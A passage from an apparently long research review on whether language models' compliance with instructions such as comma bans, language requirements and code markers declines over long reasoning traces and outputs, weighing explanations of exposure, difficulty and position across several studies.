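The reward raised Qwen3-32B's overall compliance from 13% to 64%, as the training view would predict. It had no effect on JSON compliance, which the GRPO formula may explain. If every attempt at a question breaks the rule, every attempt scores zero, so none beats the group average and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. A model therefore can't learn to obey this way unless it sometimes obeys by chance. The uppercase results had a standard deviation of 29 points across runs, perhaps because only some runs produced a compliant trace early.

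The same problem may explain why the reward had so little effect on Nemotron. Its language score stayed at 27%, almost exactly the share of language instructions that require English. If Nemotron always reasoned in English, all its attempts would pass on the English prompts and all would fail on the others. Attempts at the same prompt would then have equal scores, so Nemotron would learn nothing from the reward.

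Corrections avoid this difficulty because they show the model what it should have written. In Yakovleva and colleagues' illustrative example, the prompt asks for reasoning in Chinese but the model starts in English, so the first correction comes at the first step. After a few more corrections, the model continues in Chinese without help. This fits the ideas that failure begins early and that recent text can help keep a rule in force.

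After training with edits, 97% of Qwen3-32B's traces obeyed their instruction throughout, even though the prompt still stated it only once. Distance from the instruction evidently does not make these rules impossible to follow. But this result does not prove that a lack of such training caused the original failures, since training might have strengthened the model's attention to a distant rule or shortened the traces. Comparing trace lengths before and after training, and recording where the first violation occurs, would help rule out these possibilities.

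Some of what the model learned also carried over to new rules. Yakovleva and colleagues tested three instructions absent from training, such as dividing the reasoning into four labeled sections. Before this training, Qwen3-32B followed them in 2% of its traces. The compliance reward raised this to 30%, and corrections from a fixed set of earlier traces raised it to 68%.

*From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (Puerto, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports further signs that models learn to follow instructions separately in the trace and in the main response. The paper tested Qwen3 models on IFEval's constraints and scored the two parts separately. Between the 1.7-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter models, compliance rose from 70% to 90% in main responses but only from 34% to 38% in traces. Larger models seem to improve mainly in the text that developers train them to polish.

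Puerto and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on up to 3,000 examples, many with traces that another model had rewritten to follow instructions about style, format or type of reasoning. This raised Qwen3-8B's compliance in traces from 39% to as much as 76%, although the training examples used different types of instruction from those in the test. In that version, compliance in main responses fell from 87% to 47%. The fall may be partly because the smallest training set paired traces that followed instructions with ordinary answers, which could teach a model to follow instructions in the trace and ignore them in the answer.

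## The view that length only accompanies failure

Longer traces could fail more often even if a model were as likely to follow an instruction at token 8,000 as at token 80, because they give the model more chances to violate the instruction and tend to come from harder problems.

### How a constant risk adds up

Exposure means the extra chances to break a constraint that a longer text brings, as in the earlier example of a constant slip rate. If every sentence has the same chance p of containing a comma, and n is the number of sentences, then

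chance that the whole trace complies = (1 − p)^n

If p, the chance that any one sentence breaks the ban, is 1%, a trace of 10 sentences obeys the ban 90% of the time, one of 100 sentences 37% of the time, and one of 500 sentences less than 1% of the time. The instruction's effect does not weaken as the trace grows, so a researcher who scored sentences instead of traces would find 99% compliance at every length.

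By the same formula, if texts of one length comply at rate c, texts k times as long should comply at rate c^k. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with a ban on commas in 99.2% of ordinary responses, and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct in 97.5%. At a constant slip rate, compliance in responses 25 times as long would fall to 82% for Llama and 53% for Qwen. A model that almost always complies in short responses could therefore break the ban in nearly half of its long ones. These predictions are rough because they rest on one failure by Llama and three by Qwen, in 120 responses each.

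Exposure explains very low scores less well. In tests by Yakovleva and colleagues, Qwen3-32B obeyed the comma ban in 26% of its traces before extra training. For compliance to fall that far from 97.5% from exposure alone, a text would have to be about 53 times as long as the short responses, or about 16,000 tokens if those ran to 300. Some traces get that long, but it seems unlikely that most of them did.

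### Where the simple formula goes wrong

People were using this calculation before anyone applied it to instructions. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, trace it to the AI researcher Yann LeCun and others, who argued in 2023 that small errors at each token must make long outputs unreliable. Arbuzov and colleagues object that tokens differ in risk and that errors don't occur independently. They estimate that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and propose a formula with two error rates:

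chance of a correct text ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

Here k is the number of tokens that depend on distant context, e_key is their error rate, and e_non is the much lower rate for the other tokens. The formula combines earlier findings and has not been fitted to any benchmark, but it suggests a better way to count exposure. For a ban on commas, exposure is the number of places where a comma would be natural, such as after "However" or between the items of a list. Such risks can be uneven. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed a ban on colons in only 65.8% of responses, largely because it often writes headings such as "Step 1:".

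A model can break a ban in any sentence, but it has only one chance to write a required closing phrase, whether the text has 10 sentences or 500. If length matters only because it adds chances to fail, bans should fail more often in longer texts and closing phrases shouldn't. Word limits depend on length directly, since a longer text can break a maximum but more easily meets a minimum such as "at least 300 words". Fu and colleagues included both kinds of limit in MathIF. When Kwon and colleagues gave models a second attempt at a question, the new traces were often shorter and met the word limit for that reason, which they warn is not necessarily a sign of better performance.

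Failures also tend to cluster. *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark of conversations with several constraints, measures a parallel case in which the number of constraints grows instead of the length. Models satisfied each program-checked constraint between 33.4% and 40.1% of the time, however many there were. However, they fully complied in 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two, and 12.5% with three. Joint compliance dropped even though individual constraints didn't get harder, as exposure predicts, because each added constraint is another chance to fail.

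The drop was smaller than the simple formula implies, though. Even at 40.1% compliance per constraint, independent failures would leave 16% of tasks fully compliant with two constraints and 6% with three. Failures evidently cluster in certain tasks. If traces behave the same way, assuming a single slip rate for all of them will exaggerate how fast compliance falls with length.

### Difficulty as a common cause

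Hard problems might both lengthen traces and cause failures. There is good evidence that they lengthen traces, at least in some models. In *m2sv* (2026), a benchmark in which models match maps with street-level photographs, Gemini 3 Pro produced longer traces on the items that took people longer to solve. However, two fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-VL-8B produced traces of nearly the same length at every difficulty level. Models like these would be useful for testing this view, because if their compliance fell on harder problems while trace length stayed the same, length couldn't explain the drop.

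The effect of difficulty on compliance is less certain. Average compliance across all 23 models in the MathIF tests was clearly higher on GSM8K, the easiest source, than on the other four. Fu and colleagues conclude that models are more likely to follow constraints on easier problems. However, OlympicCoder-32B satisfied every constraint in 36.67% of GSM8K prompts and 38.33% of AIME prompts, and both Open-Reasoner-Zero models also did slightly better on AIME.

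The results on Minerva and Olympiad, two of the harder sources, fit this view less well. All but one of the 23 models complied more often on Minerva. Yet DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solves 23% of Minerva problems and 40% of Olympiad problems, and all the models that Fu and colleagues trained themselves also scored lower on Minerva. If difficulty caused the failures, compliance should have been lower on Minerva. Models may get Minerva problems wrong after fairly short traces, and compliance would then follow length more closely than difficulty. This is hard to tell because Fu and colleagues don't report trace lengths for each source.

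Supporters of the difficulty explanation usually assume that a hard problem leaves a model with less capacity for side requirements. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) found signs of such competition when it added keyword constraints to mathematics tasks. Eight models satisfied more than 94% of the constraints on average, but their score for solving the underlying task averaged only 84%. Most of the drop in that score came with the first five constraints. Competition for capacity doesn't by itself explain why a model would drop a constraint, since these models mostly kept the constraints and did worse on the task.

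Fu and colleagues tested four models and found that adding constraints caused a larger relative drop in accuracy on GSM8K than on AIME, which has harder problems. Capacity limits should have the opposite effect, because models have the least spare capacity on the hardest problems.

### Adding a second task

Mittal tested the effect of extra work by adding a task to each prompt while leaving the instruction unchanged. The test used 90 IFEval prompts, six for each of 15 types of constraint. Each prompt already had a small task, such as writing an essay in capital letters. The added task followed the words "Additionally, please also complete the following". The table shows the share of responses that satisfied the constraint, with response lengths averaged over the three models.

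| Added task | Response length (tokens) | o4-mini (%) | DeepSeek-V3.1 (%) | Llama-3.3-70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 538 | 86.1 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
| Trivia question | 558 | 82.2 | 83.0 | 87.8 |
| Multiple-choice question | 610 | 82.0 | 77.4 | 86.2 |
| One arithmetic problem | 624 | 83.6 | 78.5 | 81.9 |
| News summary | 629 | 77.5 | 78.9 | 86.8 |
| Three arithmetic problems | 977 | 71.1 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
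| Five arithmetic problems | 1,150 | 66.7 | 72.2 | 70.4 |

Every added task lowered compliance in every model, but harder tasks did not always lower it more. DeepSeek-V3.1 complied more often when given three arithmetic problems than when given one, and a multiple-choice question lowered its compliance about as much as an arithmetic problem did. The o4-mini results are harder to interpret because some of its responses to the longer tasks may have been cut off. Mittal capped its output at 2,048 tokens, and its hidden reasoning counts toward that cap.

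Longer responses give a model more chances to break a constraint, which could account for part of the decline. Adding five arithmetic problems roughly doubled the length of the response. If every constraint were a ban that the model broke at a constant rate per token, the extra length alone would have lowered compliance to between 73% and 79%, not far above the 67% to 72% that Mittal observed. But the multiple-choice question added only 72 tokens, and DeepSeek-V3.1's compliance fell by 12 points, while the same calculation predicts a fall of about one point.

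Adding an arithmetic problem hurt end requirements most and prohibitions hardly at all, which is the opposite of what should happen if exposure were the cause. Even when Mittal put up to five constraints in one prompt and added as many as three arithmetic problems, all three models obeyed the comma ban every time.

Mittal's explanation is that material from the added task comes to dominate the model's internal state and leaves the constraint with less influence. This is close to the idea of limited capacity. But Mittal also read 187 cases in which a model solved the added task and broke a constraint it had followed without that task. Many suggest a simpler explanation. In 44, the model wrote the required ending in the middle of its response and then kept writing.

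In one of these, the prompt asked for a rap song about Alexander the Great and said to finish the song with "Peace!" and add nothing after it. The added task was to summarize a news article. The model, o4-mini, ended its song with "Peace!" and then wrote the summary, which the checker marked as a failure. Many readers would say the model did what the prompt asked. The steep losses for end requirements therefore partly reflect confusion about which text the rule covered, and that part can be explained without distance or difficulty.

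Another 55 cases involved what Mittal calls a domain shift, where the model follows the rule in the original task but drops it in the new one. DeepSeek-V3.1, told to avoid commas, rewrote a sentence about a sculpture without any. Its answer to the arithmetic problem that followed contained two, one of them in "Zeke's team has 7 more, so it has 13 + 7 = 20 players". The response was only a few lines long, so the rule was still close by, but the kind of text had changed, and explanations of arithmetic often use commas.

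### Separating difficulty from length

Mittal's added tasks increased both workload and response length. Kwon and colleagues tried to separate the two statistically in their ReasonIF data. They used accuracy as a measure of difficulty, assuming that models get harder questions wrong more often. For each model, they compared average accuracy with average compliance in the trace across their five sources of questions.

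The two rose together in all six models, with an average correlation of 0.784 (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none). Kwon and colleagues recognized that trace length could explain this, since harder sources also produce longer traces. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) gives reason to take this concern seriously. It examined how models' internal states change as they write, and found that raw measurements mix the effects of difficulty with the mechanical effects of a longer output.

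To adjust for length, Kwon and colleagues calculated a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two quantities are related once a third is held fixed. Writing A for accuracy, C for compliance and L for trace length, the standard formula is

r(A, C given L) = [r(A, C) − r(A, L) × r(C, L)] ÷ √[(1 − r(A, L)²) × (1 − r(C, L)²)]

where r is the ordinary correlation between two quantities.

| Model | Correlation of accuracy and compliance | After adjusting for length | Change |
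|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 | 0.863 | 0.335 | −0.528 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.387 | 0.101 | −0.286 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.768 | 0.600 | −0.168 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.928 | 0.925 | −0.003 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.991 | 0.990 | −0.001 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.768 | 0.790 | +0.022 |

All six correlations stay positive, which Kwon and colleagues take as confirmation that models follow instructions less on harder problems even after accounting for length. But the models differ widely. Length seems to explain almost none of the relationship in GPT-OSS-20B, while accounting for it removes most of the relationship in Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1.

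Each of these numbers comes from only five data points, so a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and a partial correlation about 0.95. Only GPT-OSS-20B meets both thresholds.

Chance differences in the mix of instructions could also affect the scores. Kwon and colleagues assigned instructions at random, which leaves only about ten questions for each type of instruction in each source. DeepSeek-R1 always followed the language instruction in its trace and never followed the uppercase or JSON instruction, so a few extra language instructions in one source would noticeably raise the model's score there. The word limits are less of a concern because Kwon and colleagues set them separately for each source, so the longer traces on hard problems had looser limits.

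If length only accompanies difficulty, the correlation between length and compliance should disappear after adjusting for difficulty. Kwon and colleagues report only the reverse, adjusting for length, and the result of one adjustment can't be inferred from the other. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 between accuracy and compliance, −0.85 between length and compliance, and −0.9 between accuracy and length. Adjusting for length would reduce the correlation between accuracy and compliance to 0.15, but adjusting for accuracy would still leave a correlation of −0.50 between length and compliance. The results for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B could reflect a similar pattern, in which length matters more than difficulty.

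### A null result for length

In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence that length doesn't matter. They had models answer the same prompts with and without written reasoning, and found that reasoning usually lowered compliance. To test whether longer reasoning did more harm, they measured the change in compliance score for each prompt when reasoning was added, and correlated it with the number of reasoning tokens.

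Across 13 models and two benchmarks, the correlations between length and the effect of reasoning ran from −0.176 to 0.153, and 20 of the 26 were within 0.1 of zero. Even the strongest correlation means that length accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the effect. Subtracting the score without reasoning helps because it removes much of the difficulty that a prompt has in both conditions. The weak correlations are roughly what one would expect if difficulty were the real cause of failure.

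The two most negative correlations, −0.176 and −0.161, are for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, two small models that DeepSeek-AI trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Both come from IFEval, which has 541 prompts, so chance is an unlikely explanation for either one alone. But the same models had correlations of 0.033 and −0.053 on the other benchmark, ComplexBench, so the IFEval results are at most a hint that length matters more in models of this kind.

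The test may also have missed the lengths at which decay would occur. Most of the 13 models were ordinary chat models that reasoned only because the prompt told them to write their thinking after "THINK:" and their answer after "ANSWER:". The tasks, such as writing a haiku or an advertisement, require little reasoning. In the sample answers that Li, Yu and colleagues wrote to guide the models in another experiment, the thinking is often only a sentence or two, such as "Keep tone realistic and urgent. Avoid any commas." If most of the traces were only a few hundred tokens long, the study provides little evidence about what happens after 8,000 tokens.

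The prompt also told models to think about the constraints in the instruction. A model that does so restates the rule just before it answers, and longer reasoning might restate it more often, which could cancel out any harm from the added distance. A stronger test would use models that write thousands of tokens of mathematics between the last mention of the rule and the answer.

### What this view cannot explain

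If length only accompanies failure, the slip rate should not rise with position at fixed difficulty.

Difficulty has to stay fixed because mixing easy and hard problems can make the slip rate appear to rise with token position. Suppose easy problems have traces of 2,000 tokens and a slip rate of 0.2% per 100 tokens, while hard problems have traces of 10,000 tokens and a slip rate of 1%. After token 2,000, only the hard problems' traces remain, so the average slip rate rises to 1%, even though the rate within each trace is constant.

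Differences between traces can also hide a real rise in the slip rate. If half the traces for one problem have a 5% chance of a comma in each sentence and the other half have a 0.1% chance, the average chance of a first comma is 2.55% in the opening sentence. Most of the traces with the higher rate soon contain a comma and drop out of the count, so the average falls to about 0.13% among traces still free of commas after 100 sentences. A rise that appeared despite this effect would be strong evidence against a constant slip rate.

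An experiment on repetitive tasks comes close to the right conditions. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to apply one operation many times. In the simplest task, the model replaced every letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet, so each step was as easy as the last. The other tasks were adding long numbers and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. The models couldn't run code or use other tools.

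A constant error rate would make the share of fully correct answers decline exponentially with length, as in the comma example. Hou and colleagues rejected that pattern for all 19 combinations of model and task that they analyzed. Accuracy stayed high for short strings and then fell faster than exponentially. They describe the fall with the formula

share of correct answers = exp(−β₀ × N × α^(N − 1))

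where N is the number of steps, β₀ is the basic error rate, and α shows how quickly errors build up. When α is 1, the error rate is constant. With β₀ at 0.001 and α at 1.02, about 49% of answers with 100 steps are correct, compared with 90% at a constant rate. At 200 steps the shares are almost zero and 82%. Other curves fitted the results about equally well, so the finding that matters is the faster decline, not this particular formula. Mixing careful and careless attempts can't explain it, because that would make the decline slower than exponential.

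Hou and colleagues also split the quantum mechanics problems into pieces. The length at which Gemini 2.5 Pro got half its answers right rose from about 80 steps to 136 with two pieces and 155 with three. If the error rate were constant, splitting shouldn't help, since two halves contain as many chances for error as the whole.

These results show that exposure alone can't explain every failure in long outputs, but they don't show that instructions decay. Hou and colleagues measured correct answers, and a model can make a mistake while still applying the right rule. They also varied the length of the whole problem and scored each answer as a unit, so their results don't rule out that every step in a long problem, including the first, might carry more risk than a step in a short one. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, had GPT-4o mini replace words in a text, treated each word to be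 replaced as a separate trial at a known position, and recorded where each error occurred.

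## Does compliance fall between the start and the end of one text?

Comparing early and late parts of the same text is the most direct test of whether compliance with an instruction decays. Both parts come from one model answering one prompt, so differences in problem difficulty can't explain a gap between them. If the parts are equally long, each has about as many chances to break the rule, so that can't explain the gap either. But the kind of writing can change between the parts, and that could affect compliance. Kutomanov avoided this problem by using meaningless text, which stays the same kind of text throughout.

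### Replacing words in meaningless text

Each of Kutomanov's prompts began with a list of word replacements, such as "james -> hang", followed by a text of random one-syllable nouns, ten to a line. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that writes no reasoning trace, had to copy the text, making these replacements and no other changes. A program compared the copy with the correct answer word by word. A word near the end is no harder to replace than one near the start, and a mistake on one line doesn't change what the next line should be.

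The experiment covered 2,958 prompts and 642,430 replacements, with texts of 20 to 10,240 words and lists of 1 to 256 rules. Kutomanov left out any task whose correct answer would have exceeded the model's 16,384-token output limit, so, unlike in MathIF, the limit could not cut off a correct answer.

Kutomanov then estimated the effect of a word's position while holding other things constant: the length of the text, the number of rules, each rule's place in the list, and the share of words that needed replacing. The calculation also allowed some prompts to be harder than others. The odds of a correct replacement turned out to stay almost level at the start of the answer and then to fall by a constant factor each time the position doubled. Leaving out the rounded corner between these two parts, the fitted law is

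ln(odds of a correct replacement) = 18.81 + the smaller of P(v) and 17.39 − 2.67 × log₂(s)

Here s is the word's position in the answer, v is the length of the text in words, and P(v) sets the height of the plateau. This version applies to a prompt with one rule and few words to replace. More rules or more words to replace lower the odds, and replacing every word in the text subtracts about 9.4 from the right-hand side.

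Once the decline begins, the odds of a correct replacement fall by a factor of about 14 each time the word position doubles. Odds of 1,000 to 1 at word 2,000 would fall to about 70 to 1 at word 4,000 and 5 to 1 at word 8,000. The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 2.36 to 2.98, so chance can't account for the decline.

Using only the declining part of the curve, Kutomanov calculates that GPT-4o mini gets 95% of replacements right at about word 3,277 and 50% at about word 11,890. No text in the experiment was long enough to reach the second position, so that figure depends on the curve keeping its shape.

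### One limit from text length and another from position

The plateau is lower for longer texts. P(v) is zero up to about 274 words and then drops by 1.60 with each doubling of length, which divides the odds at the start of the answer by about 5. Kutomanov therefore distinguishes the limit set by the amount of text, which determines how well the model does at the start, from the limit set by position in the answer, which determines how its performance declines afterward.

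This distinction matters for any study that scores whole texts, because average compliance will fall with length if longer texts start with lower compliance. Kutomanov found both this lower start and a decline within texts. The experiment therefore supports the length claim and the position claim, at least for this model and task.

The plateau also lasts longer in longer texts. It ends at about word 80 in texts of 41 to 80 words and at about word 600 in texts of more than 5,120 words. This doesn't mean the model is more robust on long texts, because compliance starts lower in them and the decline takes longer to reach that lower level.

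Compliance seems to depend much more on how much the model has written than on how far back the rules are. The rules come before the source text, so a longer source text puts them farther from every word of the answer. At word 4,000 of the answer, the rules are about 8,000 words back if the source text has 4,000 words, and about 12,000 words back if it has 8,000. Yet the full fitted law gives almost the same share of correct replacements in both cases, 86% and 85%, and the curves for different text lengths merge late in the answer. This counts against Kutomanov's suggestion that the decline may come from the growing distance between the current word and the rules at the top of the prompt.

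Two other results support this. Kutomanov found that distance from the start of the prompt added some predictive information but could not replace either text length or position in the answer. GPT-4o mini did worst on the last rules in long lists, although those were closest to the text, which is the opposite of what a simple distance effect would produce. The rules were in random order, so the last ones were not harder in themselves.

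### Errors from losing the place

The decline may come more from copying errors than from failures to follow the instructions. In 995 of the 2,958 answers, GPT-4o mini skipped, merged or added lines, or stopped before the end. Kutomanov's scoring counts every replacement after the point of the error as wrong, even if the model kept applying the rules to the wrong line.

For texts of the same length with the same share of words to replace, the number of rules made no difference to how often the model lost its place. If the cause were an overloaded memory for instructions, more rules should have made this more common. Kutomanov proposes instead that the model keeps its place by matching the last few words it wrote to the same words in the source. Each replacement puts in a word that isn't in the source, which breaks the match. This would explain why the model lost its place more often when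 it had more words to replace.

Kutomanov fitted separate formulas for how often the model loses its place and where this happens. The table applies them and the full position law to an 8,000-word text with one rule and rare replacements.

| Position in the answer | Correct replacements (%) | Answers that have lost their place (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | Over 99.9 | Under 0.1 |
| Word 1,000 | 99 | 0.5 |
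| Word 2,000 | 96 | 2 |
| Word 4,000 | 85 | 13 |
| Word 8,000 | 60 | 53 |

The correct shares are lower than Kutomanov's headline figures because they include the effect of text length and the rounded corner of the curve. By word 4,000, lost places account for 13 of the 15 percentage points of error. At word 8,000 the two columns total more than 100%, which is impossible if the scoring counts every later replacement as wrong. The formulas agree only roughly because they come from separate fits with wide margins of error, but they suggest that most late errors in such a text come from answers that have lost their place.

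This kind of failure has no obvious counterpart in a reasoning trace, which has no source text to copy line by line. Refitting the position law on only the 1,963 answers that kept their place would show how much decline remains. Kutomanov has published the prompts and answers, so other researchers could do this without rerunning the model.

### Facts that belong at set places in a long answer

An earlier benchmark, *LongGenbench* (Wu, Hee and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024), similarly tested whether models could follow instructions while writing very long texts in ordinary prose. Its four scenarios are keeping a diary, designing a menu, designing a skyscraper and planning a city. The answers should run to about 16,000 or 32,000 tokens.

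Kutomanov's review of earlier work describes the test in more detail. Each prompt contains seven requirements that tie a fact to a place, such as mentioning the wife's birthday in the diary entry for June 29 or putting a gym on the 34th floor. Some apply to one entry, some to a run of entries, and some repeat at regular intervals. Another language model, Llama 3.1-8B, judges whether each fact appears in the right place. It agreed with human judges on all 300 cases they checked.

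In Kutomanov's summary, compliance falls noticeably after about 4,000 tokens and keeps falling toward 16,000. The dates and floors are random, so late facts should be no harder to include than early ones. But the results by position appear only as a smoothed curve, so the 4,000-token starting point is approximate.

These models also had trouble writing texts this long, and around 45% of the long answers degenerated into repetition. A model that keeps repeating one floor plan will omit the gym required on the 34th floor even if it hasn't lost track of the requirement. Qwen2-72B wrote 94.3% of the required parts at the shorter length but only 66.2% at the longer one, so about a third of the parts where a required fact could appear were missing. Unfinished answers don't explain all the failures, because Qwen2-72B satisfied only 24.0% of the requirements at the shorter length, where it wrote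 nearly every part.

Requiring a fact at one place in a text is more like requiring a closing phrase than banning commas. The *LongGenbench* results are therefore better evidence about requirements that apply at one point than about rules that apply throughout.

### First half against second half

In *LaPA²*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the two halves of much shorter texts. They used GPT-2 Medium, a 355-million-parameter model that predates instruction training, and steered it with a short opening such as "Very positive:". The main comparison used Air-Decoding, which strengthens the opening's effect by comparing the model's predictions under opposite openings. The table shows how often each half had the requested sentiment or topic.

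| Length of text | Sentiment, first half (%) | Sentiment, second half (%) | Topic, first half (%) | Topic, second half (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 94.33 | 91.83 | 93.45 | 86.05 |
| 512 tokens | 92.47 | 74.93 | 88.23 | 74.90 |

When the length doubled, the second half's sentiment score fell by 17 points, while the first half's fell by less than 2. The decline is large and appears within single texts, as the position claim predicts. But the texts are very short compared with reasoning traces, and Yang and colleagues leave anything above 2,000 tokens to future work.

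GPT-2 Medium is a small model that isn't good at keeping a story coherent, so its text may also drift for reasons unrelated to the opening. A story that starts with a happy princess can turn into one about a war. A useful comparison would be text that starts out positive without any opening to steer it. If that text drifted just as fast, the opening's weakening influence would not explain the decline.

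Yang and colleagues argue that the opening loses its effect because it gets less attention. They measured the attention that went to it at each step and found a steady fall, close to the curve

attention share = C ÷ (t + D)

where t is the number of tokens the model has generated, D allows for the length of the opening and the prompt, and C is a constant. If D is small, the share roughly halves between token 250 and token 500.

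The timing is an imperfect fit for the attention account. A curve of this shape drops fastest at the beginning. If D were 20, the share would fall by three-quarters between token 10 and token 100. But the first 256 tokens of the longer texts scored 92.47% for sentiment, and most of the loss came later. The attention account therefore needs a threshold, like the one Gamage proposes for bans, so that the opening can lose most of its attention before the text changes.

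Yang and colleagues also tested the idea by giving the opening extra weight as the text grew. Combined with a similar boost to the rest of the prompt, this raised Air-Decoding's sentiment accuracy from 96.07% to 97.67% in texts of 64 tokens and from 89.07% to 94.27% in texts of 512. The gain was larger in the longer texts, as one would expect if the boost were replacing lost attention.

The results with a simpler method, which just puts the opening in front of the text, are harder to read as evidence that the opening's influence fades. Accuracy without the boost was 67.53% at 64 tokens and 68.13% at 256, so it did not decline. The boost still raised accuracy at 256 tokens to 76.87%. It evidently made the opening's influence stronger than it had ever been, which would help whether or not that influence had faded. The boosted text was also less fluent by the usual automatic measure.

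### Marking every function in a coding session

McMillan (2026) studied a more practical case, coding agents, in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*. McMillan gave Anthropic's agent Claude Code a file of project instructions, including one to begin every new or changed function (a self-contained block of code) with the comment "// @tracked". Each function is a separate chance to comply, and a program can check whether the comment is there. Without the file, the agent wrote the comment in none of 1,669 functions, so accidental compliance isn't the concern it is in MathIF.

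The main analysis covered 1,150 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On average, the odds that a function included the comment fell by 5.6% with each further function the agent wrote in a session. At that rate, an agent that complied 80% of the time on its first function would comply about 57% of the time on its twentieth.

Compliance differed greatly between tasks, which the average does not show. The table gives compliance for the three tasks that produced many functions, counting only component files, which hold reusable parts of a web page.

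| Task | Functions 1–3 (%) | Functions 4–15 (%) | Functions 16–23 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworking a sidebar | 66 | 35 | 24 |
| Building an analytics dashboard | 98 | 66 | 14 |
| Adding a login system | 90 | 55 | 84 |

The dashboard results look like strong decay, but distance from the instruction can't by itself explain the login task, where compliance recovered late in the session even as the instruction got farther away. The kind of code also mattered, since compliance in page and layout files stayed high throughout. McMillan notes that the mix of functions changes considerably during a session, and that the study can't separate the effect of this change from the effect of position.

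McMillan also recorded where the agent first left out the comment. The agent left out at least one comment in 756 of the 1,150 sessions, and the median first omission was at the fourth function. In the three longer tasks, it missed about 38% of comments overall. If each function had independently carried that risk, the median would have been at the second function. The later median suggests that the agent followed the rule somewhat better at first, although it could also result from omissions clustering in certain sessions.

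After the first omission, the agent still included the comment 55.0% of the time, so it had not simply dropped the rule. McMillan suggests that the data may mix sessions in which the agent never properly picked up the instruction with sessions in which it did but then drifted.

Compliance also declined with Claude Opus 4.6, where the odds of compliance fell by about 3% per function, and on a second, larger codebase. Claude Opus 4.7, which ran with adaptive thinking, complied more often overall, but its compliance declined faster. McMillan draws no conclusion about the model because it also ran on a newer version of Claude Code. The whole analysis was exploratory, because McMillan noticed the pattern in the data and had not set out to test it. A session also isn't one continuous text, since the agent reads files and runs tools between functions.

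### How to measure decay within a reasoning trace

These texts are copied nouns, long documents, short pieces of steered prose and computer code, not reasoning traces. In each case, the researchers scored the output the user had asked for. In a reasoning trace, the model may restate the rule, abandon an approach or start checking its work, and its training may never have rewarded it for following instructions there. The results from these other texts show that compliance can fall with position, but they don't establish that it does so in traces.

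A researcher could test directly whether compliance falls within a trace by cutting the trace into 500-token segments and checking each one for violations. This works for rules that apply throughout, such as a ban on commas or a required language, but not for rules that require a closing phrase or JSON around the whole trace.

Traces have different lengths, so compliance in each segment should be measured only on traces that reach the end of it. Harder problems tend to produce longer traces, so the segments still won't be comparable. A simple solution is to use only traces above a minimum length, such as 5,000 tokens, and compare compliance across their first ten segments.

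The researcher should also separate first violations from repeated ones. A trace that already contains commas gives the model an example of breaking the rule, and it may keep doing so for that reason. The slip rate for a segment leaves those traces out:

slip rate = traces with their first violation in the segment ÷ traces that reach its end and had no earlier violation

The table shows why this matters, using invented results for 200 traces under a ban on commas. The totals fall from one segment to the next because some traces have ended.

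| | Tokens 1–500 | Tokens 501–1,000 | Tokens 1,001–1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces that reach the end of the segment | 200 | 160 | 130 |
| No violation before this segment | 200 | 90 | 60 |
| First violation in this segment | 80 | 9 | 6 |
| Slip rate | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Already violated before this segment | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Violated again in this segment | – | 63 | 63 |
| Segments without a comma | 60% | 55% | 47% |

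In the last row, compliance falls from 60% to 47% only because more of the remaining traces have already broken the rule. The slip rate drops after the first segment and then stays the same, and traces that have broken the rule do so again 90% of the time in both later segments. The high slip rate at the start would fit the training view better than the distance view.

Counting only first violations can still hide a real rise in the slip rate, because the traces most prone to commas drop out of the count early. Generating many traces for each problem and comparing problems separately would reduce this effect. Counting repeated violations also helps, because early and late segments of the same trace can then be compared.

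The researcher still needs to control for the content of the trace by running the same problems without the rule, which shows how often commas normally appear at each stage. Suppose 99% of early segments and 70% of late ones contain a comma without the rule, and 40% of both do with it. Compliance would be the same at both stages, but the rule would be keeping commas out of far fewer segments late in the trace.

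For a language rule, the score could be the share of words in the requested language, leaving out numbers and formulas. DeepSeek-AI used a share of this kind as a reward but calculated it over the whole trace. If the requested language is French, a trace with a score of 0.9 might have English words scattered throughout, or it might be entirely in French until it switches to English for the last tenth. Scoring each segment separately would distinguish these two cases and show whether the model ever switches back.

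Such a study would need roughly 690 traces without an earlier violation at each of the two positions to tell a slip rate of 10% from one of 15%, at the usual standards of significance and power. In the tests by Yakovleva and colleagues, Qwen3-32B obeyed the comma ban in only 26% of its traces before extra training. If about that share were still free of commas at the later position, the study would need to start with around 2,600 traces long enough to reach it.

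## Does making a model reason longer make it comply less?

An experimenter can also vary how long a model reasons on the same problems and measure whether compliance changes. This is more informative than sorting finished outputs by length, as in the MathIF bins, because differences in problem difficulty can't explain a gap in compliance.

No method changes only the length of a model's reasoning. Asking for more reasoning adds words to the prompt, switching on a reasoning mode brings in whatever habits the developer trained into that mode, and retraining produces a different model. Length settings are also imprecise. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), which varied reasoning budgets to study cognitive biases in models, found that the settings controlled length less directly than they appeared to, so it measured the tokens each model actually used.

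### Asking a model to reason before it answers

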